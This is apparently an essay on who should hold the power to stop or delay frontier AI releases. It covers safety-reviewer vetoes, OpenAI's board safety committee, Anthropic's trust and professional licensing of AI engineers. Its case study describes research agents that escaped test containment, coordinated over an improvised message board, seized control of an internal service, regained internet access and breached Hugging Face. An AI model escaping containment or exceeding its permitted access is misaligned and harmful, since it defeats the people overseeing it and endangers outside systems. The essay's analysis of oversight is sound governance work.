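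There may be a harmless explanation. A small group of senior people probably can't examine every research model, and most models may not need a review. But OpenAI could allow for this with a rule that names the events that always require one, such as a model crossing a capability threshold or breaking out of a test environment.

The first review also comes after the research stage, where OpenAI relies heavily on keeping models contained. The Hugging Face incident happened during the research stage.

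### The Hugging Face incident as a series of decisions

The break-in of July 2026 involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that did most of the damage. According to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had to decide several times, both before and after the attack, whether to let the work continue. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

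| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did | What power or rule could have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not grasp the significance | A duty to tell a reviewer who could stop the run |
| June 27 | Responders had traced an alert to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | A power or duty to stop a running test |
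| July 5–6 | Agents had crashed an internal service and gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about | A rule that such a breach cancels earlier approvals |
| July 7 | These fixes were in place | OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations | A power to refuse a restart |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led to evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face | A power to stop a running test |
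| July 23–25 | The research model had driven most of the attack | OpenAI shut down work on that family of models, then all training and use of the main one | A power over training and internal use |

A veto over public release would have covered none of these decisions, because OpenAI did not intend to release the research model and so it would never have reached a release review. The Preparedness Framework's safeguards for large-scale internal use might not have applied either, since only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model.

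The models were also less restrained during testing than they would have been in customers' hands, because OpenAI runs these evaluations with some safeguards off to learn what a model can do without them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the setup used for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation by a factor of more than 100. If reviewers gain authority only at release, they have none during testing, when the model may be considerably more dangerous.

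A veto would most plausibly have changed the decision to restart the evaluations on July 7. Staff had just found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and OpenAI restarted within two days of taking that service offline. The agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message board on July 8. If the restart had required an accepted safety case, someone would have had to explain what the agents had been doing and why they couldn't do it again. A reviewer asking those questions might well have found the team that saw the warning signs in May.

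A careful reviewer could still have approved the restart, because the agents' new route to the internet relied on a different flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. A safety case that covered only the known weaknesses could have looked convincing and still been wrong. The best reason to refuse was the more general one that these agents had already broken out and no one had worked out why they kept trying.

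June 27 is a harder case for supporters of a veto. The responders had already connected the suspicious activity to the evaluation and the message board, and they advised against stopping. More authority wouldn't have helped if they saw no reason to use it. They lacked a rule that made stopping the normal response.

OpenAI's rule for the most severe alerts is now that responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The 30-minute rule is close to a veto in practice, and it gives that power to whoever is on call, who can act faster than a committee could. Restarting can be much slower, so a company could let many people stop a run and require a senior reviewer's approval to resume it.

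Reviewers also need to know what is happening. OpenAI had not been monitoring the models' reasoning during these evaluations, but it later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI knew what to look for by then, so the replay probably overstates how well the system would have worked. Even so, 30 hours would have been ample time to stop the test.

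A later incident is a better test, because nobody knew the outcome in advance. On September 20, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The company has also built what it calls a Control Room, which can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, even if the team running the model hasn't built its own off switch. On July 29, by contrast, OpenAI found another version of the research model that it still had to shut down, days after reporting that the model family's workloads had been shut down.

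These steps show that a company can stop dangerous work without giving safety reviewers a formal veto. But OpenAI's leaders chose to take them after a public disaster. A veto is meant to let reviewers stop work when the evidence is still ambiguous and few people outside the company know about it.

Most of what outsiders know about the earlier decisions comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the restart and the attack, but not the signs in May, the advice on June 27 or the response on July 5. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed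 several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI agrees that some early signals should have led to a faster response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

It is also unclear how far up the company the warnings went. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it wrote that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know whether the committee heard about the earlier containment failures when they happened. An override rule that sends disputes to the board works only if someone in the company recognizes a dispute.

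### Would reviewers use the power well?

Reviewers who expect blame for harm but not for delay have good reason to refuse too much, and executives can't disregard a veto as they can advice. Too much refusal could even make models less safe. OpenAI runs cyber evaluations to find out which safeguards a model needs, so a reviewer who blocked all those evaluations would leave everyone less informed when deciding on its release.

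The company can reduce this problem by limiting what the veto covers. It might let reviewers block a release only over the severe harms listed in the safety framework, and require them to say what evidence would change their minds. Reviewers should also say whether they would accept a narrower step, such as a release to vetted users or a test on a machine with no outside connection. The board could hear appeals within a fixed number of days.

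There is a little evidence on how often people use a power like this. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a model delay, according to Not For Private Gain. Its requests for more information had caused other delays, and he said the company had not pushed back. This record doesn't look like excessive caution, but the reasons for the two requests are not public. Part-time directors may also be more reluctant to intervene than full-time reviewers would be.

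The harm from a mistaken refusal also depends on the stage at which it happens. If a reviewer wrongly delays a research test by a week, the company loses some research time, but customers aren't immediately affected. A mistaken delay to a public release keeps useful tools from many people. It therefore makes sense to give reviewers a stronger veto over restarts after a breach than over ordinary releases. Internal pauses can still be expensive. OpenAI says its work after the Hugging Face incident came at significant cost and delayed its frontier research.

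The risk that reviewers will refuse too rarely seems at least as serious as the risk that they will refuse too often. They work for the company, and they may own shares in it or fear dismissal. They also have to work with the colleagues whose projects they block. At OpenAI, the leadership might not reappoint a member of the Safety Advisory Group who refused too often. Giving the same people a veto without changing who appoints them could change few decisions while making the company look safer to outsiders.

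Familiarity can cause this problem as well as money, because people who see many small failures can come to regard them as normal. *Not For Private Gain* quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim. If the number is roughly right, reviewers would have faced such decisions often, and each incident that passed without harm would have made the next one easier to accept.

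Reporting to the board helps with reviewers' pay and job security, but it does less to counter habit. A default that stops the work is more useful for that, because work can continue only if the reviewer signs a statement that it is safe enough. Auditors can then look across many approvals for patterns that a reviewer handling one at a time would miss. Even with these measures, a reviewer employed by the company is not fully independent of it.

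A veto could also make other teams less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that teams that rely on an ethics board to assess risk may assess it less thoroughly themselves. This would be worst where the board had time only for a quick check of their work. Schuett and colleagues suggest making expectations clear and giving the other teams the right incentives. Requiring the team that wants a release to write the safety case helps with this, because the team loses time if a reviewer sends back a thin case.

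A veto could also let the chief executive approve anything the reviewer hadn't blocked and later hold the reviewer responsible. A company can avoid this by requiring both signatures, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did, and making each person accountable for a different judgment. The reviewer would decide whether the evidence supports the safety case. The chief executive would decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking, and could still refuse a release the reviewer had approved.

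## The case for an independent board committee or trust

Executives and safety reviewers both work for the company and may own shares in it. A company could instead give the final decision on a release to people who have no stake in its sales and owe a legal duty to a public purpose. They would hear the case that staff and executives had prepared, settle disputes between those two groups, and stop a release they thought unsafe, without running the release process themselves.

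An independent board committee or trust can take a wider view than a safety reviewer, whose job is to prevent harm. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A director who judged Astra's cyber features by that mission would have to consider both the attackers they would help and the defenders who would find flaws sooner, and would leave out only the revenue. The public would want someone to make a judgement close to this one.

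Somebody outside the company can also enforce a duty to a public purpose. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This representation is remote, but people who are not OpenAI's customers have little other representation.

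OpenAI has a board committee with direct power over releases, while Anthropic has a trust with power over who sits on its board. Board committees may become more common, since the companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 promised to have them.

### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior technical staff. Altman and people who worked for him therefore held six of the nine seats.

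In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, left the committee. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board would oversee launches and could delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

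In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which could raise money more easily. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The SSC remained a committee of the Foundation's board.

The committee already had the power to stop a release before the agreements with the two states. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safeguards, up to halting a release. Kolter told O'Brien, in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), that the agreements largely confirmed his committee's existing authority.

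They did make the power harder to remove. OpenAI must now give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Ending the agreement requires the written consent of both sides, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. These terms are much firmer than a safety framework, which OpenAI's leadership can rewrite. The California agreement also states that the committee can halt a model even where the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would permit its release.

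It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. The California agreement promises a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If a release needs the committee's approval, it can't go ahead until the committee acts, but if the committee can only order a halt, the release proceeds by default. The difference is large for part-time directors, who may hear about a launch late. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contract, including whether it remained in force. The group also pointed out that the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last updated six months before the agreements, doesn't mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a deployment. Staff preparing a release therefore work from rules that omit this power.

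### Deciding by the mission alone

The directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily weigh shareholders' interests together with the company's public purpose. But on safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders "or any other interest".

Suppose delaying a model by a month would lose OpenAI several large customers. A director of an ordinary company could treat that loss as a reason to release the model now, but under OpenAI Group's founding document, its directors could not. This rule should also protect directors who choose the delay, because an investor who lost money would struggle to show that they had neglected shareholders when they were following that document.

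But directors can still raise commercial reasons as arguments about the mission. A director might say that OpenAI needs revenue to pay for safety research, or that customers would otherwise go to a less careful developer. A director could make either argument sincerely and without mentioning stockholders. The rule probably stops the crudest appeals to profit, but it leaves directors to judge how much the mission depends on the company's success.

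The Foundation's finances make this harder, because it profits from a release even though the committee's members may not. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake in the company at 26%, worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Directors must ignore the Foundation's financial interest as a stockholder, but the Foundation is also a charity that spends its money on the mission they must pursue, so a director could honestly believe that a higher share price helps humanity.

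The rule also mentions only the company's board and members of the SSC, not executives. Altman is a director, so it binds him when he votes as one. But under the Preparedness Framework he normally approves a release as chief executive, and the rule doesn't clearly apply to him in that role.

OpenAI also has not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue. Loosening a model's cyber limits surely qualifies, but the launch date of a new agent might not. In its reading of the agreements from November 2025, Not For Private Gain noted that the term includes all actions and decisions of the committee's members. If so, the committee could bring a doubtful case under the rule just by taking it up. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's work covers far more than existential risk, including the effects of chatbots on people's mental health.

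Proving a breach would be difficult. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, citing the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Those incidents are evidence of poor safety decisions, but the rule restricts directors' reasons for a decision, and directors can make a careless one without thinking about money. An investigator would need minutes or messages showing what the directors considered, if they considered the tests at all.

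### How the committee has used its power

When the states announced the agreements, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter had a chance to rebut this a few days later, when O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, but he declined to say because its proceedings are confidential.

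In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Kolter described the committee's two formal requests for a delay. He added that "many other times" the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, which also delayed the model.

This is better than Weissman feared. But the word "requested" leaves some doubt, because the committee can require a delay. A company might agree to a request because it respects the committee, or only because the delay is a minor inconvenience. It would be more informative to know whether the committee has ever delayed a major launch over executives' objections.

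The delays caused by requests for data may be more encouraging, because they suggest that the company waits for the committee's final review. If so, the committee's power would work more like a right to approve releases than a power to stop them in an emergency. Asking for another test is also easy for a part-time director, who can do it without accusing anyone of recklessness.

Much less is known about the committee's review of GPT-6 Astra. In 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee had reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, an earlier and far less capable model. For Astra, OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and its leadership made the decision. According to a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article on OpenAI's new director, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, but the article doesn't describe what the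 committee did in Astra's case.

The gap matters because the committee was the obvious body to check a leadership that had set its own standard for Astra. It may well have asked, for example, why OpenAI accepted a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but outsiders can't tell. Confidentiality probably helps the committee get frank answers before a launch. Afterwards, the committee could still publish how long it had to review the model and whether it asked for changes, without revealing anything useful to attackers.

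### Anthropic's trust and the choice of directors

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and their main power is over its board. According to Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026, the Trust elects a majority of the directors but has no disclosed power to dismiss the chief executive. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters. A board committee covers safety and risk.

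If the trustees thought a planned release was too dangerous, they would have to work through the directors. If they persuaded the directors, the board could overrule or replace the chief executive. Otherwise, the trustees could elect different directors, but the new directors would need time to understand the problem and win a vote, and the model would probably be released by then.

The Trust is therefore poorly suited to stopping a particular launch, but it can influence much earlier decisions. Directors who take severe risks seriously can affect the safety budget, the choice of chief executive and whether the company builds a model at all. They still have to weigh shareholders' interests, as directors of public benefit corporations ordinarily do. OpenAI's rule is stricter on safety because it requires directors to consider only the mission.

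If Anthropic's founders vote together, other shareholders can't outvote them on general matters, so a chief executive with their support has less to fear from investors who want faster releases. But the other shareholders also couldn't outvote founders who had become reckless. The company's design relies heavily on the founders' judgement, with the Trust's directors as a check on it.

In 2026 the Trust gained powers over outside reviews of the risk reports. Trustees who would otherwise hear mainly from the company can now get the opinion of a reviewer they have accepted, though an unfavourable review wouldn't by itself stop a release.

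OpenAI's structure contains both kinds of power, because the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

| | Power over releases | Power over the board |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | OpenAI's SSC | The OpenAI Foundation's board; Anthropic's Trust |
| What the holder can do | Require safeguards, or delay or halt a release | Appoint and remove all directors (OpenAI); elect a majority (Anthropic) |
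| What the holder needs to know | The evidence about a particular model | How well the directors are doing their job |
| How fast it works | Before a launch, if the holder hears in time | Usually too slowly for a single launch |
| What it costs to use | A delay, which may be short | An open conflict over who runs the company |
| What it doesn't reach | The choice of chief executive, and most of the budget | An individual release, except through the directors |

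The power to dismiss executives looks greater on paper than the power to delay a release, but it is harder to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. Few directors would risk a conflict like that over one borderline launch, whereas a committee can ask for another two weeks of testing without threatening anyone's job.

For decisions about deployment scope, direct power is probably the more useful of the two. But a committee with only that power is still vulnerable to executives who bring it one hard case after another, because it can't replace them. The safest arrangement would give both powers to people outside management and keep those who choose the directors off the board. OpenAI has both powers but doesn't keep the people who choose directors off the board. Anthropic has a separate trust, but the trust lacks direct power over deployment.

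### Part-time members and what they are told

The SSC's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive.

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, seems to see the Foundation's role narrowly. He testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about research staff, and the research does happen in the company. But his answer left out that the agreements require a Foundation committee to check that the company ensures safety.

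Without staff, a director has to rely on summaries. A director who reads Astra's score on a set of security challenges can ask sensible questions about it, but can't easily find out whether the testers gave the model the right tools. A few full-time analysts could read the raw results, talk to the testers and check that the safeguards were running. Nathan Calvin told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. A year later, the Not For Private Gain review, which he co-wrote, found no sign that the committee had any staff.

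The Foundation may already have the means to fix this. The California agreement requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, without charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. A shortage of staff would therefore be largely the Foundation's own choice. But analysts on loan from the company would have the same divided loyalties as the company's safety reviewers, so the committee would also need some people whom the Foundation hires and pays itself.

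Keeping the committee informed is harder than staffing it. The company's leadership briefs the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee has regular contact with the safety and security teams. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever information the directors receive, including anything extra on safety. This is good access by the standards of corporate boards, but most of it depends on what executives decide to tell directors.

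The Hugging Face incident shows how committee oversight can fail when it depends on company leaders for information. The leaders hadn't grasped the warning signs in May, so they could hardly have briefed the committee on them. Requiring staff to report every escape from a test environment directly to the committee would help more than another seat at board meetings, provided someone on the committee had time to read the reports.

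Anthropic's trustees are further from the work than OpenAI's committee. They judge directors who depend on management for most of what they know, and the outside reviews are the main check on that dependence. But trustees need less detail to choose directors than a committee needs to decide on a launch. They need to know whether the board asks good questions, and they can learn that over months.

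### Directors who sit on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. The argument has some merit, since directors who help run a company learn more about it than occasional visitors. But the Foundation's strongest power is to remove the company's directors, and nearly everyone voting on a removal would be deciding whether they or a close colleague should keep a seat.

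Both states required OpenAI to reduce the overlap within a year by having a second director, besides Kolter, who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards. The second Foundation-only director, Paul Christiano, joined on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, and later founded a nonprofit for such work. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the SSC and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

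California's agreement called for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to that position. Both phrases suggest that someone would leave the company's board, but nobody did. Delaware's version asks only for two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano meets that term. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment published a year after the agreements, accepts that his appointment met California's term too. Moving an existing director instead would have made little numerical difference, since eight of ten directors would still have sat on both boards.

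Christiano's arrival probably matters more for the committee, which had only four members in late 2025. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so he is unlikely to approve a weak safety argument out of politeness. He joined six days after Astra's rollout began and therefore had no vote on its launch.

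The *Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment may have been a public relations move, and Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) notes that he joined while OpenAI faced renewed scrutiny over escaped agents. Even if OpenAI appointed him for publicity, he could still be a strict overseer. Christiano wrote that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge all developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. He is also a senior adviser at a US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He brings considerable expertise to the committee, but he is another member with a job elsewhere.

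Keeping executives off the committee doesn't remove every financial interest either. Not For Private Gain reported that six of the ten directors who served before Christiano had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Vélez and Vince run banks that buy OpenAI's products. OpenAI named D'Angelo to the safety committee in 2024. He runs Quora, whose chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer. The *Report Card* adds that he held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

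These ties could lead a director to favour either caution or early release. A bank could lose a lot if criminals get a powerful hacking tool, so its chief executive might favour caution. But customers also tend to want new models early. Under the California agreement, the company's own board decides whether an outside interest could compromise a director's judgement. A separate body, such as the Foundation's two non-overlapping directors, could make that decision more credibly, at least for members of the safety committee.

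### Who checks the committee

The California agreement requires OpenAI Group to publish a report demonstrating progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found that the company had published none by September 2026, about a month before the agreement's first anniversary. The group asked OpenAI to include how often the committee had required safeguards or delays, and what it had known about the Hugging Face incident. Both would be useful, but the agreement requires neither, so OpenAI could satisfy this term with a report that doesn't mention any release decisions.

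The Foundation's control also lasts only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board can choose to give up. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to certain major changes, including one that would end its sole right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain calls for confirmation that the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale.

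California has already sued over the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company it controls, and alleges that both knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The case may take years, but it could reveal what the committee knew in May and June, much as Musk's lawsuit revealed the committee's two requests for delay.

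## The case for licensed professionals who can refuse

Executives, safety reviewers and directors get their power over releases mainly from the company or the bodies that control it. The law could instead give part of that power to a licensed professional on the company's staff. If a model's general release required her signature, she could block it by refusing to sign, and the company could neither overrule her nor take away her licence. She would also know the model first-hand, which a part-time director rarely does.

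Professional licensing means that only qualified, registered people may do certain work, and that they can lose the right to do it. Doctors, lawyers and the engineers who design bridges work under such rules, but the people who build AI models or approve their release generally do not.

### What makes an occupation a profession

A profession controls who may join it, usually through a required course of study and an exam. Its members follow standards that experienced members write and update. Their duty to the public comes before their duty to an employer or client. When someone accuses a member of breaking the rules, other members judge the case, because outsiders often can't tell careless work from a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

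These features took time to develop. In the *Washington University Law Review*, legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) describes American medicine in the mid-1800s, when perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write and surgeons who dropped an instrument kept using it without sterilizing it again. After a wave of lawsuits, doctors campaigned for compulsory licences. Medical schools lengthened their courses, added basic science and set difficult entrance exams. Doctors did this partly to win back public trust, while bacteriology was still a young science.

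Governments tend to license work that can badly hurt people who cannot judge its quality. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, counted 229 regulated professions in Ireland, 69 of which require members to carry insurance against claims for harm. All 69 involve risks to health, safety or legal rights, which AI systems can also threaten.

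### How a seal lets an engineer refuse

In the United States, licensed engineers certify many designs by stamping the final drawings with a seal. Builders generally need sealed drawings to get a permit. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code, as it stood in 1998, the seal means the engineer takes professional responsibility for the document, judged by the accepted standards of the time. The Florida Administrative Code's *Seals* chapter presumes that sealed documents comply with the codes in force.

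The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States. Its *Code of Ethics for Engineers* allows them to approve only documents that meet the applicable standards. If someone overrules their judgement and this endangers life or property, they must tell the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If an employer insists that they seal a design that doesn't meet those standards, they must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

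These rules strengthen an engineer's position when she tells her manager that a design is unsafe. Without a licence, she can only give her opinion, and the manager can overrule her, as managers did with the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. A licensed engineer can add that signing would break a rule and could end her career. Her refusal stops the work because the project can't lawfully go ahead without a licensed engineer's signature, and the manager knows that any other licensed engineer would face the same rule.

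The seal also makes it harder for engineers to shift blame. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that the colleague in charge of that part would catch any mistake. According to Sharma, the engineer later argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, finding that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for every part of it.

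The power to withhold a seal is narrower than a general right to object, though, because an engineer has to base her refusal on a standard. She can refuse to seal a bridge that breaks the rules on how much weight it must carry, but she can't refuse to seal a sound bridge just because she thinks the town doesn't need it.

### Sharma's proposal

Sharma argues that AI engineers in the United States should need a licence to build commercial products. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not need one. She compares them to doctors who study treatments in a laboratory and don't treat patients. A federal board would decide what counts as AI engineering, including whether it covers collecting training data or testing a model. The board could later create several levels of licence, or open some tasks to unlicensed staff, as dental hygienists now do work that dentists once reserved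 for themselves.

The research exemption could leave a large gap, since it might have covered the unreleased model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in. The board could close the gap by treating all model development at a company that sells AI as commercial work.

Many universities already teach AI, and their courses have much in common, but Sharma found that very few degrees require students to study safety, security or ethics. She would make such courses compulsory. Graduates would then have to show the board they were competent before they could practise.

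Sharma's standards would include detailed technical rules as well as ethical principles. She would model them on the American Psychiatric Association's manual for diagnosing mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on the manual, reviewing research, proposing criteria, testing them in practice and inviting public criticism. She calls existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison. An AI equivalent might specify how hard testers must try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, or what a company must check before it lets in more users.

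Colleagues or members of the public could complain about an engineer to a disciplinary tribunal. Sharma borrows the procedure from medicine, where a board investigates, takes some complaints to a formal hearing and allows appeals. The board can order more training, issue a fine, restrict the kind of work someone does, or suspend or revoke their licence. American courts require a concrete and personal injury, but many harms from AI are spread thinly over large numbers of people, so a tribunal could also hear complaints that never reach court.

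People harmed by careless work could also sue the engineer for malpractice, and her employer's contracts with customers couldn't remove that right. Sharma expects that companies would pay for their engineers' insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and so would have a reason not to push staff into bad decisions. If the standards required engineers to record their decisions, victims would have a better chance of finding out what went wrong.

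Sharma compares an engineer who refuses an order to a doctor whose hospital wants her to see twice as many patients. The hospital can't demand this if it would mean giving them poor care. Similarly, if the profession prohibited open-sourcing highly capable models, Meta could not force its engineers to do it. In this example, the profession makes the main decision about how widely models are released. The engineer only declines to break its rule, which is much easier to defend than refusing because of her own opinion.

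Sharma would also apply the Hyatt Regency principle to AI. Whoever gives final approval to an engineering decision would be responsible for all the work behind it, from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

### Other versions of the idea

NSPE says that people who "design, develop, deploy, or oversee" AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure. This would cover staff who decide on a release, who could be missed if only builders needed a licence. NSPE also wants upgrades to meet the same standard of care as the first launch, which would cover later decisions such as loosening the limits on Astra's cyber abilities.

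An earlier NSPE proposal was closer to a veto. In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, NSPE called for a licensed engineer or certified individual to be responsible for protecting the public on an AI project. That person would have authority to approve or reject the project's methods and other characteristics. The current position covers more people but includes no explicit power to reject anything. NSPE's members would gain work from either version, so its support is weak evidence that the idea is good.

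A group of Irish researchers has proposed a new profession, the "AI architect". *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (2020), the first version of the proposal, argued that an ordinary employee who objects to unethical or illegal work has very few options. An accredited architect would be more secure, because the company would need her certificate before it could call its product trustworthy.

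In the 2023 version, NiFhaolain and colleagues want legislation to require an architect's signature on certain AI systems. Most programmers would need no licence. The architect would check the work at several stages of development and deployment, and oversee any substantive change to the system or the setting where people use it. She would carry insurance, and in serious cases a court could strike her off the register. Her professional duties would take priority over her employer's wishes, and the company could not dismiss her for carrying them out.

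The protection against dismissal is weaker than it sounds. NiFhaolain and colleagues write that dismissing the architect could count as wrongful, but a tribunal would normally rule after she had lost her job. The signature requirement probably protects her better, since a company gains little by dismissing one architect if the next has to apply the same standard.

Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, described another approach in the *Law Gazette* a few weeks after the Bletchley Park AI summit of November 2023. It is based on British financial regulation, which covers individuals according to what they do, whatever their job title or degree. Turner and Goodman would regulate anyone paid to develop AI systems in the course of business, including staff at nonprofits. Companies would face separate rules. Regulators could fine or ban both individuals and companies,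 and people harmed by either could sue.

Regulating people by the function they perform suits AI companies, whose staff come from many academic backgrounds. For deployment scope, the most important function is approving a release, and a law could regulate whoever does that, including a chief executive with no technical training. Turner and Goodman's definition covers people who develop systems, so lawmakers would probably have to widen it.

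### A licensed lead at a staged release

Suppose a developer has offered a new model to 50 vetted organizations for two months and now wants to open it to all its subscribers. The law requires a licensed release lead to sign first. She can certify several narrow claims that someone else could check later, but not, honestly, that the model is safe in every respect.

| What she certifies | What she would ask to see | A reason to refuse |
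|---|---|---|
| Staff ran the tests that the profession requires on the version the company will release | Complete results, including failed runs | Engineers retrained the model after the tests |
| The safeguards work in the version ordinary users will get | Attempts to break that version | The evidence comes from a more permissive version for vetted users |
| Staff investigated the serious problems found during the limited release | A list of incidents with their causes | Nobody knows why one of them happened |
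| Monitoring can cope with far more users | A trial at the expected level of traffic | Staff already have a backlog of alerts |
| The company can narrow or reverse the release | A successful rehearsal | Some customers connect in a way that the monitor can't interrupt |

The second claim would have mattered for Astra, which completed far more exploit tasks in the setting for vetted defenders than in the standard one. Two months of reports from vetted defenders would therefore have provided little evidence of how well the standard safeguards worked.

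She would not certify that the release was a good idea. As with a safety reviewer's veto, that judgement would stay with the executives.

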